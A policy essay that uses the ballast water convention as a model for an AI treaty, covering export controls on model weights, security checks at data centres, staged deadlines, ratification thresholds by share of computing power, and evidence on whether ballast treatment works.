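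荣 reports that a large model's core technology qualifies for the restricted list if the model used at least 10^26 operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. California's law and the abandoned American rule use the same threshold for operations. The ranking test never goes out of date, but officials would have to choose whose ranking to use.

China treats a transfer as an export if restricted technology moves from inside the country to outside. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports how the Ministry of Commerce applies this test. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad is an export, but it can receive an automatic licence if the servers belong to the developer's own cloud. Access through programming interfaces, apps, websites and online software services is not an export. Neither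 is installing a lightweight version on a user's own device, even though some weights cross the border in that case.

The controls do not cover technology that is already public. A company publishing restricted technology for the first time would get an automatic licence, which the ministry says would in practice mean clearance as soon as the company files. The licence would not block publication, but it would give the government a record of what companies release.

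The open-source exemption removes much of the draft's practical effect on today's best-known models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 all have more than two trillion weights, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion, is in the global top ten. 荣 expects the open versions of Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek to face no real restriction. ERNIE 5.0 would still be restricted because its developer has kept it closed.

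The registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final list takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first tell the ministry who will receive it, in which country, for what use and at what expected price. The requirement covers sales, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, so it would apply to a deal like the one between Manus and Meta.

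| Event | US rule of January 2025 (never enforced) | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying to the developer's own data centre abroad | No licence in most countries for American and allied companies that met security standards | Automatic licence available |
| Giving weights to a foreign company | Presumed refusal outside 18 allied destinations | Licence for restricted models, ban for some others |
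| Publishing weights | Outside the control | Automatic licence, and already public models outside the control |
| Use through an interface | Outside the control | Outside the control |
| Foreign takeover of the developer | Left to separate rules on foreign investment | Registration required |

Two rival governments thus separately arrived at similar definitions. Both depend on where the copy is and who holds it, treat a company's own data centres more leniently, and exclude use through an interface. A treaty could probably adopt these shared terms without long negotiation. But the agreement on interfaces may not last. The June order did cover such use, and AsiaOne cites a Reuters report from July that Chinese officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

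These are also national rules that serve each country's own purposes. Neither gives a foreign government any right to check which weights have left, and each country would be content for weights to come in.

### Checks where the weights start

The most promising place to control model weights is the building that holds them. A developer can limit how much data leaves, keep records of every copy and submit to security audits, and an inspector could check that it does all three.

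A limit on outgoing data works because a model's answers are much smaller than its weights. Suppose a data centre handles a million conversations at once, each producing 50 tokens a second at four bytes a token. It sends out 200 megabytes of text a second. A thief who took over all of that capacity could remove a terabyte of weights in 83 minutes, but customers would notice. Using only 1 per cent of it to avoid notice would take almost six days, or more than a year and a half at a site with 10,000 conversations.

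The limit is thus much stronger at small sites, and it does not stop a technician from carrying weights out on a portable drive. A secure site would also have to search people and equipment on the way out, and destroy old drives on the premises instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

Custody records are less useful for weights than for chips. Inspectors can check chip records against factory output, but anyone with access to weights can make another copy, with no production count to reveal it. Theft of weights is also harder to notice than theft of a chip, because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. The records can still show where authorised copies are and who had access to each, which helps investigators after a leak.

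A security audit assesses how hard it would be to copy the weights. Auditors can find out how many employees are able to read them, whether the files are decrypted only inside the chips, and whether one person can move them alone. They can also hire skilled attackers to try. A site that could keep out ordinary criminals might not keep out a foreign intelligence service, so an audit should specify the kind of attacker it covers. Like type approval, an audit would provide evidence that a system can work, but it would not prove that nothing has leaked.

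The American rule of 2025 made security a condition of its main exception and gave companies until January 2026 to meet several of the requirements. A treaty could include a similar condition, but inspection would be unusually difficult because a foreign expert who learns exactly how a developer protects its weights could use that knowledge to steal them. A neutral auditor who reports only a security grade would reduce that risk.

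Scher and Thiergart write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that if an agreement governs how people use a model, inspectors have to watch every running copy. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and then monitoring that centre closely. Weight security is also worth having without an agreement. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might not need one, at least in the short term, if it combined strict chip controls with very strong protection for its weights.

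### Checks where the weights arrive

An inspector at the destination would want to know which models a data centre is running. If the operator has declared a licensed model, the inspector can compare a hash of the weights in memory with the hash on the licence.

A hash can confirm an honest declaration but can't find a disguised copy, because a tiny change to one weight alters the hash without noticeably affecting the model. An inspector could instead measure how similar two sets of weights are, or ask both models the same thousand questions and compare the answers. The inspector would need access to both models, and further training would gradually make them less similar.

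The bigger obstacle is that the country receiving the weights may not cooperate. Australian officers sample ballast water to keep harmful organisms out of Australia, but a government that has obtained another country's best model has a strong reason to keep inspectors away from the data centre that runs it. It could also run the model at a site inspectors don't know about, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

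Once someone has published the weights, neither kind of check can recall them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control then, and argues that export controls can still work only if they target the right chokepoints. The most likely candidates are chips and the large cloud companies that rent them out, because anyone running a powerful model at scale needs one or the other.

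Premise 4 is therefore mostly false for weights. States can make it harder to take a copy out of a building they control, and they can punish companies that export without permission. Unlike a port State, they cannot meet the carrier on arrival and forbid the discharge. An agreement on weights would have to rely on security at the source, and each side would have to accept that a leak might go unnoticed.

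### The case for open release

Controls on weights rest on the view that their spread is harmful, which many developers and researchers dispute. The Bureau of Industry and Security itself made a fair case for open release when it exempted published models. Small research groups can study a model's safety and work on defences, for example against cyberattacks. Small companies can build products that the original developer lacks the expertise to make, and many of the leading translation applications came from such companies. Governments and independent researchers can examine the risks for themselves. Only the developer, partners who negotiate with it, and anyone who steals the weights can make full use of a closed model.

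Transferring model weights can benefit the recipient, while an invasive mussel brings no comparable benefit to the lake it enters. Hardly anyone objects to the Convention's stated aim of eventually eliminating the transfer of harmful organisms. An AI treaty could not sensibly aim to eliminate the transfer of weights, so it would have to decide which transfers do more harm than good.

The bureau concluded that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, partly on grounds that have since weakened. In January 2025 it knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. By October 2026, a model with fully public weights was in the global top ten. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, publishing its weights makes that help available to everyone, and the developer cannot withdraw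 the model if its dangers are discovered later.

The permanence of published weights is also an advantage. When Anthropic switched off Mythos and Fable in June, customers who depended on them had to stop or find a substitute overnight. Nobody could have cut off a hospital or a foreign ministry running published weights on its own machines in this way. Open models protect countries without a leading developer against decisions made in Washington or Beijing, and those countries would be reluctant to sign a treaty that took this protection away.

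In the United States, a control on publication would also raise a constitutional question. Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the source code of encryption software was protected speech, though the court later withdrew the opinion. The argument for protecting weights seems weaker, because people don't write or read them, whereas programmers write source code partly for other people to read.

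A moderate policy would leave most releases unrestricted and focus on the few models more capable than any already public. Their developers could test them for dangerous abilities before publishing the weights. The tests should use a version without safeguards, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards. Article 9 of the Convention similarly bars a suspect ship from discharging ballast water until it can do so safely.

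## Ratification thresholds, staged deadlines and the trial period

Premise 5 is that states will join a treaty and that duties can begin before the technology is mature. The ballast treaty is encouraging on the second point. Governments set a discharge limit before anyone had approved equipment that could meet it, gave each ship its own deadline, and held back most penalties while they learned how well the equipment worked. But it took more than twelve years for enough countries to join to bring the treaty into force. An AI treaty with the same rule for entry into force would have a harder time, because one country probably has most of the world's AI computing capacity.

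### Thirty states and 35 per cent of the tonnage

Adopting a treaty settles its text but does not bring it into force. Under Article 18, in the version published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the Convention enters into force twelve months after at least 30 states have joined. Those states' merchant fleets must together make up at least 35 per cent of the world's gross tonnage, a measure of ships' enclosed volume, before the twelve months can begin. For a state that joins once the Convention is in force, the duties begin three months after it joins.

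The two tests prevent different problems. Ratification by thirty states with tiny fleets would bind hardly any ships, while Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands could meet the tonnage test by themselves even if no other state agreed.

| Date | Event | Time since adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2004 | A conference in London adopts the Convention | – |
| June 2008 | First type approval of a treatment system | 4 years 4 months |
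| 8 September 2016 | Finland joins, making 52 states with 35.14 per cent of tonnage | 12 years 7 months |
| 8 September 2017 | The Convention enters into force, and D-2 applies to new ships | 13 years 7 months |
| 8 September 2019 | D-2 deadlines begin for existing ships | 15 years 7 months |
| 8 September 2024 | D-2 applies to all ships | 20 years 7 months |

More than 30 states had joined by 2013, so from then on only the tonnage requirement delayed the treaty's entry into force. Late in 2015, several new members brought the total so close to the required 35 per cent of the world's tonnage that IMO had to check the fleet figures, which showed it was just short. Finland's small fleet later took the total past 35 per cent. A month after that, Panama joined with about 18 per cent, which raised the total to about 53 per cent. If Panama had joined in 2013, the treaty could have been in force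 by 2014.

### Why states waited

The original timetable required new ships with smaller ballast tanks to meet D-2 from 2009 and those with larger tanks from 2012, while existing ships had until 2014 or 2016. The first approved system appeared only in 2008, so shipyards would have had a few months to start fitting equipment that nobody had used at sea for long. Regulation B-3 still uses 2009 and 2012 to divide ships into groups.

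The fixed dates then made the delay worse. Each year the treaty remained out of force, more ships passed their deadline for installing a treatment system. All of them would have had to comply almost at once when the treaty took effect, and there were not enough systems or dry docks for that. A government with a large fleet therefore had more reason to wait in 2013 than in 2005.

Cost mattered too, because fitting a system to an existing ship typically cost from several hundred thousand dollars to a few million. At an average of $1 million, fitting 50,000 ships would cost $50 billion. An owner who bought early also risked having to buy again if the equipment failed in service or if governments tightened the approval tests, as they did in 2016.

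Large registries had little to gain by joining early. Staying out would not spare their customers for long, because port States would apply the treaty to ships of every flag once it was in force. But a registry as large as Panama's could delay entry into force for everyone by staying out, an option that Finland never had under the ratification rule. It is hard to know how much this option influenced Panama's government.

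### A deadline for each ship

IMO members solved the problem of the fixed dates by tying each existing ship's deadline to a survey it already had to undergo, the one for renewing its oil-pollution certificate. The certificate lasts up to five years, and the renewal survey often coincides with dry-docking, when a yard can cut into the pipework without taking the ship out of service a second time.

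Under the final version of regulation B-3, a ship must meet D-2 from its first renewal survey after 8 September 2017 if that survey falls on or after 8 September 2019, or if the ship had a renewal survey in the three years before the treaty took effect. Otherwise it has until the second renewal survey.

| Last renewal survey before September 2017 | Next survey | D-2 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | March 2019 | March 2024 (second survey) |
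| October 2014 | October 2019 | October 2019 |
| June 2017 | June 2022 | June 2022 |

On a normal five-year cycle, every existing ship's deadline fell between September 2019 and September 2024, so yards could expect about a fifth of the fleet each year. Duties began on the day the convention took effect. Until its deadline, a ship could meet them by exchanging its ballast at sea under D-1, a crude method that every ship could use with the pumps it already had.

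The drawback was that the staged deadlines treated some ships arbitrarily. The first two ships in the table had surveys seven months apart in 2014, but their deadlines were more than four years apart. Owners could also postpone a deadline by bringing a survey forward, and many did. A ship due for survey in October 2019 could be surveyed in August 2017 instead, and would then not need a treatment system until August 2022.

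New ships had a similar loophole. The Convention treats a ship as constructed once the yard has laid its keel, or has assembled 50 tonnes or 1 per cent of its structural material, whichever is less. A ship at that early stage on 7 September 2017 therefore counted as an existing ship.

An AI treaty would need a similar recurring date. One candidate is the date when owners of large clusters replace their chips, which they do every few years. The treaty could require secure logging on all chips installed after a set date and exempt older ones until their owners scrapped them. Exempting old chips would matter less than exempting old ships, because a ship lasts 25 years or more while the stock of AI chips grows very fast. If the world's total computing power doubled every year, chips installed before the set date would provide at most half of it after one year and an eighth after three.

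Developers would have the same incentive as shipowners to act before the deadline, and could stockpile chips that lack the new features. A rule that applied to new training runs would be harder to avoid in this way, provided the treaty defined when a run begins. Counting a run as begun once its first batch of data had gone through the model would repeat the mistake of the 50-tonne threshold for ships, because developers could start runs early to avoid the rule.

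### The trial period

In July 2017, two months before the Convention took effect, IMO's environment committee set up the experience-building phase. In its three stages, governments gather data on how the treaty works, analyse it, and amend the treaty based on the findings.

During this phase, a port State should not fine, detain or exclude a ship just because its discharge fails a D-2 test. This protection applies only if the ship has an approved system and the crew has maintained and operated it properly and has not ignored a fault shown by its monitors. A ship with a broken system or no certificate is not protected, which is why officers could detain ships over ballast faults in the 2025 campaign.

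The arrangement was fair to owners who had bought approved equipment in good faith, and it made sense while nobody knew how reliable port sampling was. But it also meant owners had much less reason to worry about failing a test, since those whose papers were in order could release water over the limits for years without a penalty.

The phase also has no fixed end date. It ends when the resulting amendments take effect, so any delay in agreeing on them prolongs the protection. Governments seem to find it easier to extend such periods than to end them. For example, IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus on global shipping* reports agreement in principle to extend a separate trial period, for guidelines on underwater noise, by two years to the end of 2028.

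Long transitions also cause confusion. According to IMO's report of the committee's spring 2026 session, India and several co-sponsors asked for a common interpretation of the dates by which systems approved under the 2016 guidelines had to be in place. They said port inspections in the 2025 campaign had shown that the rules were inconsistent. DNV told its customers that the committee decided these systems count as meeting the newer Code and may stay aboard.

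For AI, a trial period would suit checks with unknown error rates. If inspectors re-ran part of a training run and the weights did not match, they could record the result and ask questions without accusing the developer of a violation. The developer would still have to declare its chips and admit inspectors from the first day. The treaty should end the trial period on a set date unless the parties vote to continue it. A decade without penalties may be tolerable for ballast water, because most dirty discharges do not start a biological invasion, but a single forbidden training run could produce a dangerous model.

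### Amending the annex by silence

Article 19 of the ballast treaty allows technical rules to be changed by tacit acceptance, which means that parties who don't object are treated as consenting. If every change needed a new round of ratifications, the treaty would still be on its 2004 timetable.

After a Party proposes an amendment, IMO circulates it at least six months before the committee considers it. Two-thirds of the Parties present and voting must support it, and at least a third of all Parties must be present. An amendment to the annex, which holds the technical rules, counts as accepted after twelve months, or on another date the committee chooses, unless more than a third of the Parties object. It enters into force six months after acceptance.

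Suppose the treaty has 99 Parties. Only 33 need to attend, and if all of them vote, 22 can adopt an amendment. Blocking it then takes 34 objections, so governments that are indifferent or miss the deadline help it take effect. A change to the treaty's main articles instead requires two-thirds of the Parties to say that they accept it, and it binds only those that do.

A Party can opt out of an amendment to the annex by objecting to it. The other Parties then treat the objecting Party as a non-Party for that amendment, and under the rule of no more favourable treatment they can hold its ships to the new standard in their own ports. The objecting Party mainly keeps control over its own ports and waters.

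An AI treaty could copy tacit acceptance more easily than any other part of the Convention, but the standard periods would be too long for a compute threshold. At the rate of algorithmic progress that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that was right on the day of the vote would need to be about 2 × 10^25 when it took effect 18 months later.

The drafters could shorten the periods, since Article 19 already lets the committee choose the date of acceptance. They could also write the decline into the annex, so that the threshold fell on a set schedule unless the parties voted to change it. Developers would then know the limits in advance. The threshold might fall too fast or too slowly, but the parties could vote to correct it, and the rule would not weaken if they did nothing.

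### The amendments of 2026

The review has reached its last stage. At MEPC 84 in spring 2026, the committee approved a package that adds discharge tests to routine surveys and sent it to the next session for adoption. MEPC 85 met in London from 30 November to 4 December, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*.

On 5 December it was still unclear whether the ballast amendments had been adopted at the session. Press coverage focused on the deadlock over climate rules. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), a summary of the session for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, does not mention ballast water.

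DNV expected a start date of spring 2028, which fits the standard timetable because 18 months from 4 December 2026 is early June 2028. The trial period would end on the same day, after more than ten years, and ships that fail a discharge test would lose the protection it gave them.

Changes to the Code for approving treatment systems could delay the Convention's amendments. BIMCO (2026) expected the two to enter into force together, but the committee did not finish the Code changes in the spring. These would introduce an endurance test and more challenging test water. According to IMO's report, Global TestNet, an association of test facilities, objected that its members could not reliably produce water with as many organisms as the draft required. BEMA, the equipment makers' association, thought the draft changes were too broad.

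If adoption has slipped, the next opportunity is the full session in October 2027, because the April session will last only one day and continue the climate talks. Eighteen months later is April 2029. The shipowners' association ICS expects the whole review to conclude by autumn 2028, according to TheSeaNation's *ICS Driving Practical Ballast Water Outcomes for Global Shipping*. Revising a treaty in light of experience is sensible, but this revision has taken nearly as long as bringing the treaty into force.

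### The American rules

The United States regulates ballast water under its own laws, which the Coast Guard enforces on ships of all flags in American ports. A 2012 Coast Guard rule set nearly the same limits as D-2, so a ship that meets one standard usually comes close to meeting the other.

The two standards differ mainly in which organisms they count. D-2 limits viable organisms, and IMO accepts tests that count only those able to reproduce, but the Coast Guard's rule limits living organisms, and the agency refused to accept such tests. Ultraviolet light often leaves algae alive but unable to reproduce, so some systems needed a stronger dose or slower pumping to pass in the United States.

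The Coast Guard also requires its own type approval. It granted the first one in December 2016, almost five years after it issued the rule. In the meantime it gave thousands of ships extra time to comply, and let others use systems with foreign approvals for up to five years. The United States therefore needed a transitional arrangement too, even though it didn't need other governments to agree to its rule.

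The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulated the same discharges as the Coast Guard, through a permit under the Clean Water Act. In 2018 Congress passed a law to merge the two systems. The EPA published its new standards in October 2024, and the Coast Guard then had two years to write rules to enforce them.

Manufacturers pay for two sets of tests, and owners have fewer systems to choose from. A bulk carrier that loads grain in New Orleans on one voyage and ore in Brazil on the next needs equipment with both approvals, and its crew may have to change settings between ports and file different reports. The numerical limits match because American officials helped negotiate D-2 and then adopted it at home. The burden would have been much heavier if the limits had differed.

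The United States did the treaty little harm by staying out, for two reasons. American officials also wanted clean ballast water and could insist on it in American ports. The tonnage test counts ships by flag, and American-registered ships make up only about 1 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage, so their absence did not make the 35 per cent threshold noticeably harder to reach.

### Computing power in place of tonnage

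In an AI treaty, the obvious replacement for tonnage is each country's share of the world's AI computing. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI compiled data on about 500 large AI clusters. The United States had about 75 per cent of their combined performance, China about 15 per cent, and all other countries about 10 per cent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so the true shares could be rather different.

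Let s be the largest country's share and t the share that the treaty requires. The other countries can pass the test without the largest one only if

1 − s ≥ t

If the treaty needs ratification by at least 30 countries that together hold at least 35 per cent of the world's AI chips, any country with more than 65 per cent can block it. At 75 per cent, the United States has a veto, because all other countries together hold only 25 per cent. It also meets the 35 per cent threshold by itself, so the treaty could enter into force without China if the United States and 29 countries with no AI chips ratified it.

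The veto depends little on the exact figure. The table shows how much of the remaining computing the joining states would need to hold to reach 35 per cent without the United States.

| American share | Everyone else | Share of the rest that must join |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | Impossible |
| 65% | 35% | All of it |
| 60% | 40% | 88% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |

Even at 60 per cent, the treaty would need China and nearly every other country with large clusters. American companies own many clusters abroad, so counting by owner would give the United States a larger share than counting by host State. Shares of computing can shift in a year as much as shares of tonnage do in a decade. Unless the treaty fixed a date for the count, it could meet the threshold on one quarter's figures and miss it on the next, as nearly happened with tonnage in 2015.

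On Epoch AI's figures, countries other than China have 85 per cent of AI compute, so raising the threshold to 90 per cent would require both the United States and China to ratify. This would reassure each that the other was bound, but either could block the treaty.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited greenhouse gas emissions, came close to failing this way. It needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones that together produced 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001. Russia had 17 of the remaining 64 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect without it. Russia ratified in late 2004, some months after the European Union agreed to support Russian entry into the World Trade Organization. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is more rigid. It names 44 states that must all ratify,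 and it has not taken effect since it opened for signature in 1996.

The 30-state requirement is easier to meet but would mean less. Landlocked Mongolia is a Party to the ballast treaty because it runs a ship registry. Many countries with no large clusters might join an AI treaty out of conviction or in return for aid, but their membership would do little to restrain training. It would still help if they agreed not to host clusters for developers trying to escape the rules.

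The Convention shows that many states will accept ship inspections, but it does not show that the states an AI treaty needs would join. It reached its ratification threshold without the United States, which an AI treaty modelled on Article 18 probably could not do.

### What a powerful opponent can do

The United States stayed outside the ballast treaty without trying to stop it. A recent dispute at IMO over the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut ships' greenhouse gas emissions, shows what can happen when the United States is hostile. The framework would set two levels of targets for the emissions from a ship's fuel, and a ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units". The money would go into a fund to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner.

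IMO members approved the draft net-zero shipping framework in April 2025. That October, delegates met to adopt it but voted to postpone the decision for twelve months, Mishra (2025) reported for the UN's news service in *Talks on net zero shipping framework shelved as nations fail to reach consensus*. They did not adopt it in December 2026 either. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline that emerged instead, which starts with a single level of targets, leaves the figures open, and might let companies comply by investing for profit in clean-shipping projects.

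The rules would now take effect in 2029 at the earliest, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Even that schedule is uncertain, as IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, called the outline "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

According to Carbon Brief, most IMO members support the framework, including the EU, China and Brazil. The United States and Saudi Arabia led the opposition. The Maritime Executive cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the framework. The threat matters because those ships need to use American ports. Here the United States used the same authority that makes port State control work to stop a common rule.

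The voting rules also helped the opponents. The framework would amend MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, and an adopted MARPOL amendment fails if a third of the Parties object or if the objecting Parties have half the world's tonnage. Large flag States joined the opposition, which made the tonnage threshold easier to reach. The ballast treaty has no tonnage rule for objections.

The failure had causes besides the threats. Oil producers had their own reasons to resist, and a charge on fuel is more contentious than a duty to install a filter. Gao reports that Dominguez also blamed changes of government and unexpected conflicts, and thought that forcing a vote would make later work harder. Still, a determined minority stopped the framework twice, even though it had majority support, a finished text and an experienced organisation behind it.

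An AI treaty that the United States opposed would be in a weaker position. Washington could threaten to withhold advanced chips as well as access to its ports and markets, and few countries could find substitutes. China could apply similar pressure to countries that depend on its trade or its open models. The climate dispute suggests that the drafters should settle the main terms with both governments before they count votes, although it doesn't show that either would oppose limits on AI.

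### Twenty years and the pace of AI

An AI treaty adopted today that moved at the pace of the ballast treaty would reach its ratification threshold in July 2039, enter into force in July 2040 and apply fully in July 2047. ChatGPT came out only four years ago, so a treaty on that timetable would regulate machines that its drafters could not have foreseen.

Other treaties need not take as long as the ballast convention, however. States were in no hurry, the harm built up slowly, and thousands of private owners had to buy equipment. Arms control treaties have moved much faster when the main parties wanted them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. It entered into force six months later, and by June 1991 the two sides had destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under each other's inspection.

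AI is closer to the missile case in that a handful of companies in two countries do most of the advanced training. A limit could take effect without 50,000 separate installations, but two rivals would first have to trust the checks, and the better checks are still under development. An agreement that began with counting chips and admitting inspectors could start sooner, as ballast exchange did.

### Rules by one state or a few

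The ballast record partly supports the common view that governments need not wait for a world treaty. In 1993, eleven years before the treaty was adopted, the United States began requiring ships entering the Great Lakes to exchange their ballast water at sea. The Convention's preamble acknowledges that several states had already acted individually, and Article 2.3 lets Parties take stricter measures, alone or jointly, if these are consistent with international law. Early national rules gave crews practice and manufacturers a reason to invest.

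National and regional measures can also produce incompatible rules. After the climate talks stalled, Alasdair Wishart of IMarEST warned of "a fragmented patchwork" of such measures, which could delay investment and lead owners to buy technology that later rules do not favour. Shipowners faced this problem when they had to satisfy both IMO and the Coast Guard. Incompatible rules do real harm, though usually less than having no rules for a decade.

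A port State that acts alone still protects its own harbours, but a host State that limits its own AI developers gains much less if rivals carry on. It is therefore useful to sort the possible duties by whether they are worth adopting alone. Protecting weights from theft, reporting incidents and keeping a register of chips all help the country that adopts them, even if no other country does. A cap on training compute mainly helps if the other leading countries accept one too.

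A small group could adopt the first kind of duty soon and work out common methods for checking compliance. It could then promise to accept the cap only once named rivals had accepted the same limit and the same inspections, so that no member would have to go first. The United States and China would keep their vetoes, but only over the cap.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed something of this sort for its G20 presidency. On 30 November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the proposed "Manchester Compact" would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

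The G20 is a good place to start because its members host nearly all of the world's large clusters, including those of the United States and China. Its leaders issue political declarations that need no ratification, so a compact could apply from the day they endorse it, with no threshold to reach or twelve-month wait.

But the G20 works by consensus, so either power could block or dilute the text, and a declaration would not oblige any government to admit inspectors. "Independent checks" could range from an audit by a firm the company chose to an inspection by a foreign official in the data centre. The promise would be worth more if the compact stated who does the checking, what they may see and the date by which checks must begin.

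Voluntary texts can lead to binding ones. IMO's Assembly issued ballast water guidelines in 1993 and a fuller version in 1997, and much of their content, such as ballast exchange at sea, later became compulsory under the Convention. The Convention was adopted eleven years after the first guidelines and became binding thirteen years after that.

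## Whether the ballast rules reduced harm, and how one could tell for AI

Premise 6 is that the scheme reduces harm and that one can tell. For ballast water, one can check whether ships carry working equipment, whether their discharge meets D-2, and whether fewer species become established. The evidence of success is weaker for the measures closer to the harm itself. Most ships now have treatment systems, and officers in the 2025 inspection campaign detained fewer than 2 per cent of ships over ballast faults in each of the three regions with available figures. But when scientists sample the treated water, between a third and a half of ships fail. Nobody yet knows whether D-2 has prevented any invasions. The best evidence that ballast rules can prevent them comes from the Great Lakes, where older and cruder rules applied.

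### What treated ballast water contains

Sarah Bailey of Fisheries and Oceans Canada, a government department, has worked on several of the main studies of ships in service. *First evaluation of ballast water management systems on operational ships* (Bailey, Brydges and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of 29 ships with 14 different treatment systems. Fourteen ships clearly failed, with 18 to 3,822 organisms of 50 micrometres or more per cubic metre, against a limit of fewer than ten. *Biological testing of ships' ballast water indicates challenges for the implementation* (Outinen, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) compiles results from 228 ships. *Effectiveness of ballast water management systems in the Great Lakes* (Casas-Monroy, Deb and colleagues, 2025) reports on water sampled both before and after treatment.

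Commercial laboratories have tested more systems, mostly when they were new. Riviera Maritime Media's *Why BWMS commissioning testing can fail* reports the experience of the testing company SGS. Ocean News' *More Than 30% of Installed BWTS Fail PSC Inspections* gives figures that Global TestNet, the association of test facilities, sent to IMO in 2024.

| Source | What the testers sampled | Failures |
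|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues | Treated discharge from 29 ships arriving in Canada, 2017–2018 | 48% over the limit for larger organisms |
| Outinen and colleagues | Treated water from 228 ships, 2017–2023, taken from the discharge pipe or the tank | Almost half of samples over the same limit |
| Casas-Monroy and colleagues | 11 pairs of samples from 10 ships, 2019 and 2022 | 36% over the same limit |
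| Ocean News | Systems in service | 29–44% over the same limit |
| Riviera Maritime Media | About 677 newly installed systems, to the end of 2023 | 13% failed commissioning |

Several of these samples are small, and Casas-Monroy and colleagues used whatever ships were available. With 11 pairs, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 15 to 65 per cent. Casas-Monroy and colleagues also cite a failure rate of 30 per cent from Outinen and colleagues, who report almost half, perhaps because the two figures cover different samples. Even so, the results are fairly consistent. Bailey, Henein and colleagues report in *Implementation of the Ballast Water Management Convention* that experts who met in Halifax, Nova Scotia, in May 2024 also put compliance for the larger organisms at about 50 per cent.

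Nearly all ships met the limits for smaller organisms and for microbes, but those limits are easier to meet. In the untreated water that Casas-Monroy and colleagues sampled, the smaller organisms were never more than 20 times over their limit, while the larger ones were up to 10,000 times over.

A ship can fail even though its treatment system kills almost everything. If the untreated water holds u larger organisms per cubic metre, the share that the system must remove is at least

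required removal = 1 − 10/u

One ship took on ballast water at Hamilton, on Lake Ontario, that contained 107,577 larger organisms per cubic metre. Treatment removed 99.3 per cent of them, but the discharge still had 803 per cubic metre, 80 times the limit. Meeting the limit would have required removing 99.99 per cent. Casas-Monroy and colleagues attribute all the failures to Hamilton's nutrient-rich harbour, although their results include a failure from the Calumet River in Illinois.

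They conclude that such reductions substantially lower the risk of invasion. That is probably right, but the benefit depends on how many organisms survive and how easily they breed. A 30,000-cubic-metre discharge with 803 larger organisms per cubic metre releases about 24 million of them, instead of 3.2 billion without treatment. If they all belong to one species and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of founding a population, treatment cuts the risk of invasion from 96 to 2.4 per cent. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, an invasion is practically certain with or without treatment.

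Shipping Australia (2024) reported that Global TestNet had found average reductions of 93.3 per cent for the larger organisms and 94.4 per cent for the smaller ones, and had called this a consistently high efficiency. Chen and co-authors complained that new systems cut organisms only about sixteenfold, a reduction of about 94 per cent. The two seem to agree on how well the equipment performs but disagree about whether that is good enough.

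### Why ships pass when new and fail in service

Outinen and colleagues found that ships did better in commissioning tests than in later compliance tests, perhaps because of how ships prepare. According to *Technical considerations for sampling ballast water to determine compliance* (2024), a policy brief by Californian researchers and regulators, ships often clean their tanks before a commissioning test and take on water from places with few organisms, such as the open ocean. A broken system can then pass, which is the same flaw Cohen and Dobbs found in the microbe tests.

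Equipment also deteriorates, and crews use it in ways its designers did not intend. The policy brief mentions films of bacteria growing on ultraviolet lamps. On one ship that Casas-Monroy and colleagues visited, the crew had switched off some lamps to save power, and water sometimes flowed faster than the remaining lamps could treat it. On another, the control panel was overheating. A port officer might catch faults like these, but the brief also reports that properly functioning systems can fail.

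Outinen and colleagues found no significant improvement in compliance between 2017 and 2023, although Bailey and colleagues had hoped in 2022 that it would improve as crews gained experience.

Quick tests could reveal more failures, but they cannot yet fully replace microscope counts. In the Canadian comparison *Examining the performance of three ballast water compliance monitoring devices*, 10 of 20 marine samples exceeded the limit for larger organisms according to microscope counts, while 14 did according to a device that measures ATP. A port State that detained ships on the device's reading alone would probably have detained some that complied.

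### The fall in Great Lakes invasions

The United States and Canada have regulated ballast in the Great Lakes long enough to see some effect on invasions. The 1993 rule requiring ships to exchange ballast water at sea appeared to fail. *Bridging Troubled Waters* (Holeck, Mills and colleagues, 2004) found that the apparent rate of invasion had risen since the voluntary guidelines of 1989 and the 1993 rule.

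The exemption for ships that declared no ballast undermined the rule, because these ships made up most of the traffic. Their "empty" tanks held an average of 47 tonnes of leftover water and 15 tonnes of sediment, according to biologist Anthony Ricciardi's article in The Conversation, *Ballast water management is reducing the flow of invasive species*. After unloading cargo, these ships pumped in lake water, which mixed with the residue, and discharged the mixture at their next port.

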